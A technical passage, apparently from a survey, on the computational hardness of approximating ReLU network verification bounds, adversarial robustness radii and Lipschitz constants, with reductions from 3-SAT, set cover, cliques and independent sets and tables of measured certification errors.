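- If δ is at least 1/2, the task is trivial. Return 1/2 both times, since no number in [0,1] is further than 1/2 from it.
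- If δ is below 1/2, the task is NP-hard and coNP-hard.

Efficient algorithms can get as close as we like to the best load in the knapsack problem, but no efficient algorithm can guarantee approximating the minimum here to within 0.49.

The theorem covers every activation function that Wang and colleagues call squashable, meaning that it can be used to build a non-decreasing function that levels off at two different heights. The sigmoid and tanh already level off this way, and ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) levels off at 0 and 1. Multiplying the input of such a function by a large number makes it close to a step function, and step functions can evaluate logical formulas. For example, a step at 1.5 applied to x + y computes "x and y" for inputs that are 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues have to track ranges of values at each stage of the proof because a sigmoid is never exactly a step and inputs can lie between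 0 and 1, although with ReLUs the calculation can be exact.

### Four ReLUs per clause

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, July 2026), a technical report, gives a compact construction for ReLU networks. The report uses it to study networks with random noise in their weights, but the construction also gives a short proof of the dichotomy.

The proof again starts from 3-SAT. A formula has m clauses, each containing three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation and the three literals in a clause involve different variables. Let u be the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. The formula is satisfiable exactly when u = 0. Each variable becomes an input xi between 0 and 1. The value ℓ of a literal is xi if the literal is the variable and 1 − xi if it is its negation.

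The clause from the first section, 1 − ReLU(1 − ℓ1 − ℓ2 − ℓ3), doesn't work on the whole box. If every input is 1/2, every literal is worth 1/2 and every clause gets its full value of 1, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The original proof for Reluplex had a gap at the same point. Soltanalian avoids the problem by making in-between values costly. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

- ReLU(ℓ1 − 1/2), ReLU(ℓ2 − 1/2) and ReLU(ℓ3 − 1/2), each with output weight 2/3;
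- ReLU(L − 1/3), with output weight −1, where L = (ℓ1 + ℓ2 + ℓ3)/3 is the average literal value.

The first three reward true literals, and the fourth cancels the excess when more than one literal is true. The network's output g is the sum of the contributions from all clauses, and the table shows the contribution from one clause.

| Literal values | First three ReLUs, weighted | Fourth ReLU, weighted | Total |
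| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

At a corner of the box, then, a true clause contributes 1/3 and a false one 0. Soltanalian proves that no other point of the box does better than the best corner, so

max g(x) = (m − u)/3, over all x in the box.

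His proof adds up the losses over the whole formula, but one can also argue clause by clause:

1. No clause contributes more than 1/3. As ℓ goes from 0 to 1, (2/3)ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) stays at 0 until ℓ = 1/2 and then rises in a straight line to 1/3, so it is never above ℓ/3. The first three ReLUs therefore contribute at most L in total. The fourth subtracts at least L − 1/3, which leaves at most 1/3.
2. A clause whose literal values are all at most 1/2 contributes at most 0, because its first three ReLUs output 0 and the fourth can only subtract.
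3. Take any x in the box and round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1 (1/2 goes to 1). If the resulting assignment leaves a clause false, then all the clause's literal values at x were at most 1/2, and by step 2 it contributes at most 0 at x. By step 1, every other clause contributes at most 1/3. The assignment leaves at least u clauses false, so g(x) is at most (m − u)/3.
4. Some assignment leaves exactly u clauses false, and g equals (m − u)/3 at the corresponding corner.

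Soltanalian also compared the formula with an exact mixed-integer solver on 18 random Boolean formulas of 18 to 47 clauses, whose networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs. The results agreed up to rounding error.

### Stretching the difference to the full range

A satisfiable formula gives a maximum of m/3, and an unsatisfiable one gives at most m/3 − 1/3. For a large formula this difference is tiny compared with the range of g. However, we know in advance where it lies, so one more layer can magnify it. Let s = 3g − m + 1 and

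q = min(1, max(0, s)) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

The maximum of s is 1 − u. If the formula is satisfiable, this is 1, and q reaches 1 at a satisfying corner. If it is unsatisfiable, s is never positive, and q is 0 on the whole box. The network f = 1 − q therefore has outputs in [0,1], and its minimum is

- p* = 0 if the formula is satisfiable;
- p* = 1 if it is not, in which case f is the constant 1.

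Suppose that an efficient algorithm estimates the minimum of every such network with an error below 1/2. Given a formula, we build f, which has two hidden layers and 4m + 2 ReLUs, and run the algorithm on it. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the estimate is below 1/2. This would solve 3-SAT efficiently, so P would equal NP. The same comparison recognises unsatisfiable formulas, so the task is also coNP-hard. The algorithm may overestimate or underestimate the minimum, and its error may approach 1/2 as networks grow, as long as it stays below 1/2.

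A weak guarantee would therefore be worth as much as a strong one. With an efficient algorithm whose error is at most 0.49, we could find the minimum of any ReLU network with outputs in [0,1] to within 0.001:

1. Ask whether some input gives an output below 1/2. This question is in NP, so we can efficiently translate it into a 3-SAT formula with the same answer.
2. Build f from that formula, run the algorithm on f and compare the result with 1/2. This answers the question and halves the interval that contains the minimum.
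3. Repeat with the midpoint of the new interval. After nine rounds its length is 1/512, and its midpoint is within 0.001 of the minimum.

The steps also suggest why verification is harder to approximate than knapsack. If we know where a gap between possible output values lies, we can add a layer that magnifies it, and the enlarged network is still an instance of the verification problem. A knapsack problem has no such layer. The same method works for other constructions. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), for example, reduces 3-SAT to networks whose maximum is a known number n if the formula is satisfiable and at most n − 1 otherwise. The same clipping turns these maxima into 1 and 0.

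Some hardness remains without magnification. Without the clipping layer, g ranges from −m/6 to m/3, so h = 2g/m + 1/3 has outputs in [0,1]. If we assign each variable by a coin flip, each clause is true with probability 7/8, so some assignment always satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. The maximum of h is therefore between 11/12 and 1 for every formula, and the fixed answer 23/24 is never off by more than 1/24. By a 2001 theorem of Johan Håstad, which Soltanalian also uses, it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses, for any fixed ε above 0. Guaranteeing any fixed error below 1/24 for h is therefore NP-hard, so the dichotomy also holds, on a smaller scale, for networks with one hidden layer and no clipping.

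### An unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses

Three variables give eight different clauses that contain all three, one for each choice of which variables to negate. In the formula consisting of all eight, every assignment makes exactly one clause false. For example, setting all variables to false violates only "v1 or v2 or v3". So m = 8, u = 1, the maximum of g is 7/3, and f is 1 everywhere.

In the triangle relaxation, the input ℓ − 1/2 of each literal's ReLU ranges from −1/2 to 1/2, so the upper side of its triangle is ℓ/2. With the weight of 2/3 this becomes ℓ/3, and the three literals of a clause contribute at most L. The output of the fourth ReLU is at least L − 1/3. Each clause can therefore contribute up to 1/3, and the bound on g is m/3 = 8/3. The relaxation uses the same inequalities as step 1 of the proof but lacks the rounding argument in steps 2 and 3.

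For example, the relaxed problem attains 8/3 with every input at 1/2. At that point, the relaxation allows each literal's ReLU to output 1/4, while its true output is 0 and the true value of g is −4/3. The same point attains m/3 for every formula, satisfiable or not, so the relaxed maximum of s is always 1, and so is the bound on q.

Soltanalian pairs the unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one of the same size. He makes the satisfiable one by removing the clause that is false when all variables are false and duplicating one of the others. Each network has 32 ReLUs before clipping.

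| | Satisfiable formula | Unsatisfiable formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum of g | 8/3 | 7/3 |
| Triangle bound on g | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| Maximum of q | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle bound on q | 1 | 1 |
| True minimum of f = 1 − q | 0 | 1 |
| Relaxed bound on that minimum | 0 | 0 |

On the second network, the relaxation gap is 1, the entire output range. Always answering 1/2 would have been closer to the true minimum. This failure of the triangle relaxation doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, since anyone can check the numbers.

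Stronger methods solve this small example. Relaxing the whole first layer at once gives the exact maximum of g, as it does for any network with one hidden layer. Branch and bound can split each input at 1/2, which makes eight parts. In each part, all the literals of one clause have values at or below 1/2, so that clause contributes at most 0. This limits g to at most 7/3 and raises the relaxed bound on f to 1. But with n variables this splitting produces 2^n parts, and computing the convex hull of a layer is intractable in general.

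### What a sound bound can guarantee

The threshold of 1/2 applies to estimates that may be too high or too low. A verifier needs a lower bound L that is never above p*, which is a stricter requirement. The trivial lower bound of 0 can be too low by as much as 1.

Unless P = NP, no efficient relaxation can guarantee a lower bound less than 1 below the minimum. Suppose an efficient method always returned such a bound. The bound would be positive for every unsatisfiable formula, where the minimum of f is 1, and at most 0 for every satisfiable formula, where the minimum is 0, so checking its sign would decide satisfiability efficiently. If P ≠ NP, every efficient sound relaxation, not only the triangle, must therefore return 0 or less on some network whose output is 1 everywhere.

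The same limit applies to attacks, because an efficient attack that found a value below 1 whenever f has one would also decide satisfiability. Combining a relaxation with an attack does not remove the limit. If, on every such network, either the relaxation returned a positive lower bound or the attack found a value below 1, the pair would decide satisfiability. So for any efficient pair, there is a network on which their bounds leave the whole interval from 0 to 1 open.

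The shape of f shows why the search for an input is hard. The reward (2/3)ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) equals (ℓ − d)/3, where d is the distance from the literal's value to the nearer of 0 and 1. Adding this up over all clauses gives

s ≤ 1 − (the sum of d over all 3m literals in the formula).

So f is below 1 only very close to a satisfying corner. With 20 variables, each appearing at least once, the region around one such corner takes up less than 10^−18 of the box. Everywhere else f is flat, so its gradient gives an attack no direction to follow. A smarter attack can use g or single neurons instead of the output, but the proof still applies if the attack is efficient.

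### No useful approximation factor

The first section showed that a factor guarantee on the raw margin would decide exact verification, because such a guarantee has to get the sign right. One might hope for better if the output is always positive. The same q rules this out. For a small number e > 0, let

r = e + (1 − e)q.

This network's outputs lie between e and 1, and its maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and e if it is not. Suppose an efficient algorithm returns a number between 1/c times the maximum and the maximum itself, with c smaller than 1/e. That number is at least 1/c, which is more than e, if the formula is satisfiable, and at most e if it is not, so the algorithm would again solve 3-SAT. For minima, one can use 1 − (1 − e)q, whose minimum is e if the formula is satisfiable and 1 if it is not.

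Answering e without looking at the network is always correct to within a factor of 1/e, so the factor version has its own dichotomy. The value of e enters the network only through numbers in the output layer, and writing 2^−k takes about k binary digits, so a thousand extra digits are enough to make e = 2^−1000. An efficient algorithm therefore cannot guarantee even a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the network's description.

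Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, state a theorem that sounds broader, that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum of a ReLU network over a polyhedron within any multiplicative factor, even with one hidden layer. They credit the NP-hardness to a 2025 paper by Froese and others and extend it to networks with few inputs, which a later section covers. Their proof constructs networks whose maximum is positive in one case and zero or negative in the other.

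This proof seems to show only that it is hard to tell zero from a positive number, which no approximation factor makes easier, so "any factor" adds little to the hardness of exact verification. This limitation doesn't apply to r, which is never smaller than e, but r needs a second hidden layer for the clipping. For networks with one hidden layer and non-negative outputs, the function h above rules out only factors below 12/11.

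### A reduction from cliques

The networks of Froese and colleagues with one hidden layer come from a problem about graphs instead of formulas. Each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the question is whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. This problem, Multicolored Clique, is NP-hard. The reduction needs only one input per colour:

1. Give every node a positive whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 are a possible start.
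2. For each colour c, add a function of xc with a spike of height 1 at the number of each node of that colour. A spike falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. It takes three ReLUs: ReLU(8t + 1) − 2ReLU(8t) + ReLU(8t − 1), where t is the distance from the peak, counted as negative on the left.
3. For each pair of colours, add a function of the sum of their two inputs. It has a spike of height 1 at the sum of the two node numbers for every edge between these colours, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4.
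4. Add up all these functions. There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 of them, and each lies between 0 and 1.

If the graph has such a clique, setting each input to the number of the chosen node puts every function at its peak, and the output is T. Conversely, if some input gives an output of more than T − 1, every function must be positive there. So each xc is within 1/8 of the number of one node of its colour, and the sum of any two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum for those two nodes. Sums for different pairs of nodes are different whole numbers, so the only spike that can be positive is the one for these two nodes. That spike exists only if the two nodes share an edge. Since this holds for all pairs, the nodes form a clique.

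For example, take three nodes, coloured red, green and blue, with the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Here T = 6. With all three edges present, the input (1, 2, 4) gives 6. If the edge between red and blue is missing, the function for that pair is 0 everywhere and the maximum is 5.

Subtracting T − 1 from the output gives a maximum of 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 if there is none, which proves the any-factor theorem. Clipping the result to [0,1], as before, proves the additive dichotomy again. The second hidden layer matters for this step because the clipped network computes the zero function when there is no clique, and Froese and colleagues report that deciding whether a network is zero everywhere is NP-hard with two hidden layers but takes polynomial time with one.

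### For every algorithm, some network

These proofs show that if P is not NP, then for any efficient algorithm and any error δ below 1/2, there are networks with outputs in [0,1] on which the algorithm's answer is off by more than δ. These networks may depend on the algorithm and on δ. The result holds whether the algorithm solves a convex relaxation, passes messages, runs branch and bound for a limited number of steps, or uses another neural network to guess. For randomised algorithms, the corresponding assumption is that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems they can solve efficiently with a small probability of error.

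Any efficient algorithm fails to approximate the minimum on infinitely many networks, because if it failed on only finitely many, one could repair it by storing their minima in a table. Different algorithms may fail on different networks. No single network is hard for every algorithm, since a program can have that network's exact minimum written into it. Hardness is a property of an infinite family of networks and concerns how computing time grows with their size.

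The proofs do not show that the minimum is hard to approximate for any given trained network. They use networks that encode logical formulas or graphs, and there is no obvious reason why training on photographs would produce similar ones. Soltanalian notes that his theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard either. The proofs do show that no tool can guarantee to be both fast and accurate to within 0.1 on every network. Some natural restriction on the networks might exclude the hard cases, but several obvious candidates fail. Two 2026 preprints, *Iterated Narrow Networks* and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, state similar results for networks only four neurons wide.

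The theorem also limits attempts to avoid the problem by changing the network. The 2020 theorem of Baader, Mirman and Vechev provides approximating ReLU networks with accurate interval bounds, and Wang and colleagues extend it to all squashable activation functions. Their construction takes exponential time, and the dichotomy explains why. If an efficient procedure could turn any network with outputs in [0,1] into one whose interval bounds were within some δ < 1/2 of the original's true range, then one pass of interval arithmetic through the new network would solve the hard task.

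### True properties without short proofs

So far the obstacle has been computing time. A slow search could be acceptable if it produced a proof that others can check quickly. When a property is false, an input that violates it is such a proof.

Call a proof short if its length is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of the problem and an efficient checker can confirm it. If every true property of a ReLU network had a short proof, the question "is p* ≥ 0?" would be in NP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* shows that this question is coNP-complete, so NP and coNP would then be equal. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, and if they do, some true properties have no short proof.

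A property can be hard to prove even when it holds by a wide margin. For an unsatisfiable formula, f is 1 everywhere, so the property f(x) ≥ 0.01 holds with almost the largest possible margin. A short proof of this property would also be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and unless NP = coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability.

Verifiers that produce proofs face this limit. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes one such proof format, a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. Each leaf lists multipliers for its linear constraints. The checker multiplies each constraint by its number and adds the results. If the sum is an obvious contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1, no bad input exists in that case. Checking a leaf is easy, but there may be too many leaves to check. According to *Abstraction-Based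 Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of the proofs from the verifier Marabou depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Splitting each input at 1/2 produces only eight leaves for the formula with eight clauses, but about a million for a formula with 20 variables. Unless NP = coNP, no other method keeps the proofs short for every unsatisfiable formula.

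The multipliers in the dual methods of earlier sections are also short proofs, since anyone can recompute the bound from them. So if NP and coNP differ, there are true properties for which no choice of multipliers gives a non-negative bound, however long the optimisation runs. The convex hull of a whole network gives the exact minimum, which is consistent with this result only because checking one of the hull's inequalities can be as hard as the original problem, as the maximum-cut example showed.

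## The distance to the nearest adversarial input and the Lipschitz constant

The hardness results so far concern the minimum of f on a fixed input set. Many tools instead compute either a distance within which no input changes the class or a limit on how fast the output can change. Multiplying the output by 1000 scales the minimum but not the distance, so an approximation factor for the distance makes sense without fixing an output range. Both the distance and the limit on the output's rate of change are still hard to approximate.

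### Two ways to certify a distance

Let a be an input that the network classifies correctly, with f(a) > 0. The adversarial distance r0 is the distance from a to the nearest inputs where f is negative. Any r ≤ r0 is a safe radius, meaning that no input closer to a than r changes the class. Both depend on the norm used to measure distance. The l∞ norm takes the largest change to any coordinate, the l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, and the l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. The boxes in earlier sections are balls in the l∞ norm.

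Any method that bounds the minimum of f from below also gives a safe radius, because r is safe if the lower bound over the ball of radius r is non-negative. Weng and colleagues use binary search to find the largest such r for each wrong label, and report the smallest of these radii.

In the three-input example, f equals 2.5 minus twice the difference between the largest and smallest inputs. f is negative only when this difference exceeds 1.25. From the centre (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), if inputs may leave the unit box, the smallest change in the l∞ norm that brings the difference to 1.25 raises one input by 0.625 and lowers another by 0.625, so r0 = 0.625. On a box of radius ε around the centre, the triangle relaxation gives the lower bound 2.5 − 6ε on f, so it certifies a radius of at most 5/12, or about 0.417.

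The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which |f(x) − f(y)| is at most L times the distance between x and y, for all x and y. Since f must fall by f(a) before turning negative, f(a)/L is a safe radius. For a ReLU network, L is the largest size of the gradient. This size is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives for l∞ distances, the largest of them for l1 distances, and the Euclidean length of the gradient for l2 distances. In the example, the partial derivatives are −2 for the largest input, 2 for the smallest and 0 for the other, so L = 4 for l∞ distances. The safe radius 2.5/4 = 0.625 is exact.

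The radius f(a)/L certified by a global Lipschitz constant L is usually much smaller than the distance from a to the nearest adversarial input. For example, f(x) = 1 − 100 ReLU(x − 5) has L = 100, which certifies a radius of only 0.01 around 0, although f stays non-negative up to x = 5.01. A local Lipschitz constant L', which covers only a ball of radius ε around a, can certify a larger radius, equal to the smaller of f(a)/L' and ε. In the example, f is constant on the ball of radius 5 around 0, so L' = 0 and the whole ball is safe.

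Overestimating L makes the safe radius smaller but keeps it valid, whereas underestimating L can certify a radius within which adversarial inputs exist. The simplest overestimate is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, point out that this product is exact only if the activation functions line up the most stretched output of each matrix with the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In an idealised case with random directions, each activation layer multiplies the overestimate by about π, so the product is about 100 times too large for a network with five weight matrices.

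Fast-Lip, the second method of Weng and colleagues, bounds each partial derivative separately. It finds the unstable neurons using ranges from linear bound propagation, then bounds each derivative using the on/off settings of those neurons that make it largest. In the three-input example, each derivative can reach 2 in size, but not all at the same point. Fast-Lip adds the three bounds and gets 6 instead of 4, so it certifies 2.5/6, or about 0.417, which happens to match the triangle relaxation.

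### Set cover as a distance problem

An algorithm has approximation factor α if it always returns a safe radius r with r0/α ≤ r ≤ r0. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for the l1 norm achieves α = (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that goes to 0 as n grows.

The proof starts from the set cover problem. Given n elements and d sets, the task is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element. A series of papers ending with one by Dinur and Steurer in 2014 showed that no efficient algorithm can approximate this number within (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP. The reduction turns the number of sets into a distance:

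1. Create one input uj for each set and start with all inputs at 0. A value of uj near 1 means that we choose the set.
2. Pass each input through a gate tj = ReLU(uj − 1 + δ) − ReLU(δ − uj), where δ = 1/d. The gate outputs −δ at uj = 0, rises to 0 at uj = δ, stays at 0 until uj = 1 − δ, and then rises to δ at uj = 1.
3. For each element, take the maximum of the gates of all sets that contain it. This maximum is positive if we have chosen at least one of those sets.
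4. Let F be the minimum of these maxima over all elements. ReLUs can compute both maxima and minima.

The class changes where F is positive, so f = −F in the notation used here. At the starting point, F = −δ. Wherever F is positive, the sets whose inputs exceed 1 − δ cover every element. If the smallest cover has k sets, at least k inputs have to move by more than 1 − 1/d. Moving the inputs of those k sets by just over that amount is enough to change the class, so r0 = k(1 − 1/d) in the l1 norm. A safe radius within a factor α of r0 therefore gives the size of the smallest cover within the same factor.

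For example, take the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}. No single set contains all three elements, but any two together do, so k = 2 and r0 = 4/3. At (1, 1, 0), F is 1/3. At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), F is 0 because the middle part of each gate is flat and outputs 0 for a half-chosen set.

In the proof, n is the number of elements, but in the theorem it is the number of neurons. The network also needs ReLUs for the gates, the maxima and the minimum. In the hard instances, the number of these ReLUs is at most a fixed power of n, so its logarithm is at most a constant times ln n. The proof therefore establishes hardness of approximation within a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of neurons, but the constant of proportionality may be less than 1.

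The reduction depends on the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the inputs. The l∞ norm measures only the largest change, so moving every input by some amount gives the same distance as moving one input by that amount, and r0 would be 1 − 1/d for every set cover instance.

### Measured factors of two to three

The same paper compared its certified distances with the true ones. The table shows averages over 100 images in the l∞ norm. The certified distance is the larger of the values from Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, and the exact distances come from Reluplex, which could handle only the smallest networks.

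| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Certified | Exact | Found by attack | Attack ÷ certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1024 | 0.0308 | not available | 0.1291 | 4.2 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1024 | 0.0082 | not available | 0.1303 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2048 | 0.0009 | not available | 0.0187 | 21 |

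On the two smallest networks, the exact distance is 2.5 and 3.0 times the certified distance. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's hard networks encode set cover problems and these two are trained digit classifiers. The theorem also concerns the l1 norm, for which the paper has no exact distances, and it describes what happens as n grows. With 20 to 60 neurons, ln n is only 3.0 to 4.1, so a factor of 3 would not be surprising even if the theorem applied at that size.

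The measurements do not show that a factor of 3 is typical either. They are ratios of averages, so individual images may have larger gaps. On the larger networks, the certified distance can be compared only with the distance found by the attack, which is up to 21 times as large. Part of that gap may come from the attack, which overshot the exact distance by 4% and 19% on the two small networks. Overshoot is unlikely to account for most of a factor of 21, but the data are not sufficient to rule this out.

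The best certificate depends on the norm. On the smallest network, Fast-Lip certified an l1 distance of 4.86, against 3.93 for Fast-Lin and 4.68 for the linear programming baseline that took the most computation. On an MNIST network with three layers of 1024 neurons, the product of the matrix norms certified an l∞ distance of 0.00007, about 1/300 of the distance Fast-Lin certified.

### Hardness within any factor

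An elementary construction gives a much stronger result than ln n, and it also works in the l∞ norm. It uses the network q from the previous section, whose maximum on the unit box is 1 if a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. The construction makes the class change near the starting point if the formula is satisfiable, and only very far away otherwise.

1. Replace each input xi with ReLU(xi) − ReLU(xi − 1) before passing it to q. This leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and moves all others to the nearer end. For an unsatisfiable formula, q is now 0 everywhere, not only on the unit box.
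2. Add one more input t, choose a number M ≥ 1, and define

f(x, t) = 1/2 − q(x) − ReLU(t − M + 1/2).

3. Start at the point where every xi is 1/2 and t = 0. There q is 0 and f is 1/2.

If the formula is satisfiable, moving every xi by 1/2 reaches a satisfying corner, where q = 1 and f = −1/2, so the adversarial distance is at most 1/2. If the formula is unsatisfiable, f is negative only when t exceeds M, so the adversarial distance is M.

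An efficient algorithm with an approximation factor below 2M would let us decide satisfiability by comparing its answer with 1/2. It would return a safe radius above 1/2 for an unsatisfiable formula and at most 1/2 for a satisfiable one. As with the factors for the maximum, M can be a number such as 2^1000, so even exponentially large factors are NP-hard to guarantee.

With v variables, the satisfying corner is at distance v/2 in the l1 norm and √v/2 in the l2 norm. Approximation is therefore hard within any factor below 2M/v in l1 and 2M/√v in l2, and these thresholds are also exponentially large for suitable M. So the logarithm in Weng and colleagues' theorem comes from their reduction and is not a limit on how hard the problem is to approximate.

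The construction needs only the ratio of the two distances, so it also works for inputs such as pixels, which cannot change by 2^1000. If all inputs must stay between 0 and 1, we can shrink the box for the formula to width 1/M around its centre and let the class change when t exceeds 1/2. The two distances are then at most 1/(2M) and exactly 1/2, which still differ by a factor of at least M. The large numbers now appear as weights, which make the network extremely steep near the starting point.

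Even for the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses, the triangle relaxation cannot certify a radius of 1/2, although the true distance is M. Once the radius reaches 1/2, the ball contains the whole unit box and the relaxed maximum of q is 1, so the bound on f is at most −1/2.

### From exact Lipschitz constants to approximate ones

Hardness proofs for the Lipschitz constant have become stronger in three steps. First, Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it exactly in the l2 norm is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. They reduced from minimising a concave quadratic function over a cube. Maximum cut is one such problem, and we can write down a network for it directly.

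Take a graph with N nodes and give every edge a direction. The network has one ReLU per node, one input per edge and one input per node. Each ReLU adds the inputs of the edges that leave its node, subtracts those of the edges that enter it, and adds a small multiple η of the node's own input. The network's output is the sum of all the ReLUs. The partial derivative for an edge is 1 or −1 if exactly one of its two ReLUs is active, and 0 otherwise. The squared length of the gradient is therefore

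(number of edges between active and inactive nodes) + η² × (number of active nodes).

Since every ReLU has its own input, every combination of active and inactive nodes occurs for some input to the network. If η² is below 1/N, the second term is always less than 1, so rounding L² down to a whole number gives the size of the maximum cut. But this shows only that computing L exactly is hard, since maximum cut has good approximation algorithms.

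Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, rule out good approximation of the Lipschitz constant for networks with two hidden layers. They use the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two. Each node has an input, which the first layer clips to the range from −1 to 1. Each node also has a ReLU in the second layer that is active only if the node's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. Two neighbours can't both satisfy this, so the nodes with active ReLUs always form an independent set.

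The output is the sum of these ReLUs, each divided by one plus the number of the node's neighbours. With this scaling, every active node adds exactly 1 to the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. Contributions from different nodes can't cancel, because they are only positive for an input near 1 and only negative for an input near −1. For the path 1–2–3, the largest independent set is {1, 3}. Near the point (1, −1, 1), the gradient is (1/2, −1, 1/2), and its absolute values add up to 2. In general, the Lipschitz constant for l∞ distances equals the size of the largest independent set.

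Maximum independent set is among the hardest problems to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the Lipschitz constant within a factor of n^(1−c), where n is the number of inputs and c is any fixed positive number. They state this for the l1 and l∞ norms, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (that 3-SAT has no subexponential-time algorithm). For this family of networks, always answering 1 is off by at most a factor of n, so the result leaves almost no room for a better polynomial-time guarantee.

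For networks with two hidden layers, the hardness extends beyond this nearly linear factor. Froese and colleagues report that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is NP-hard, and attribute this result to Jordan and Dimakis and to their own 2025 paper. The shortest proof starts from positivity, the problem of deciding whether a network's output is positive for some input. Positivity is NP-hard with one hidden layer. For example, in the clique construction from the previous section, the output minus (T − 1) reaches 1 if the graph has the required clique and is never positive otherwise.

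Adding a ReLU after this function, which we call g, creates a second hidden layer. If g is never positive, ReLU(g) is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If g is positive somewhere, ReLU(g) is positive there and 0 far from all the spikes, so it isn't constant and its Lipschitz constant is positive. An algorithm that approximates the Lipschitz constant within any finite factor has to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would decide whether g is positive anywhere.

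Like the any-factor theorem for the maximum, this argument only separates zero from positive values, but here we can remove that weakness without another hidden layer. Add an input t and consider

t + K ReLU(g(x)),

where K is a large number. If there is no clique, this function is just t and its Lipschitz constant is 1. If there is one, start at the point where g = 1 and raise every coordinate of x by 1/8. All the spikes fall to 0, so ReLU(g) drops from 1 to 0. The Lipschitz constant for l∞ distances is therefore at least 8K, and any approximation factor below 8K would decide whether the clique exists. K can again be exponentially large, so a guarantee remains out of reach even for networks whose Lipschitz constant is known to be at least 1.

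### How far off the estimates are on small networks

Jordan and Dimakis also built an exact method, LipMIP, which encodes both the network and the calculation of its gradient as a mixed-integer program. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound on L.

Encoding the gradient requires care because standard software can return a wrong derivative where a ReLU's input is exactly 0. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, but PyTorch takes the derivative of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for almost all choices of a network's weights, such errors can't occur.

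They used the exact values to measure the error of other estimates on networks with 60 or 70 hidden neurons. For networks that distinguished the digits 1 and 7, they compared the estimates over l∞ balls of radius 0.1. For networks trained on synthetic data with ten inputs, they compared the estimates over the whole unit box.

| Method | What it returns | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
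| Largest gradient at random points | lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER (statistical estimate from samples) | no guarantee | −37% | +28% |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP (semidefinite relaxation) | upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| Product of matrix norms | upper bound | +213% | +997% |

LipMIP took an average of 69 seconds on the digit networks, compared with 0.002 seconds for Fast-Lip. The ranking of the upper bounds changes between the two groups. LipSDP bounds the constant over the entire input space, which probably puts it at a disadvantage on the small balls around digits.

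For certification, the sign of the error in L matters more than its size. Overestimating L by 63% reduces the safe radius f(a)/L to 61% of what the exact constant gives, but the certificate stays valid. Underestimating L by 37% makes the radius 59% larger than the exact constant gives, and the larger ball may contain an adversarial input.

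## Restricted networks: where the hardness persists and where a guarantee returns

The networks in the hardness proofs for the minimum mostly have one input per variable of a formula, layers as wide as the formula is long, and exact weights, so most of these proofs leave open whether networks without these features are easier to verify. Results from 2026 show that much of the hardness remains for few inputs, narrow layers and noisy weights. Guarantees return for some functions with a special form, such as convex ones.

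### Few inputs

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions of its input space. If it has few inputs, we can list all the regions. Froese and colleagues analyse the obvious algorithm for a network with d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer:

1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane. Together, n hyperplanes cut the input space into at most on the order of n^d cells.
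2. Inside one cell the first layer is linear, so the neurons of the second layer also switch along hyperplanes there. They cut the cell into at most on the order of n^d smaller ones.
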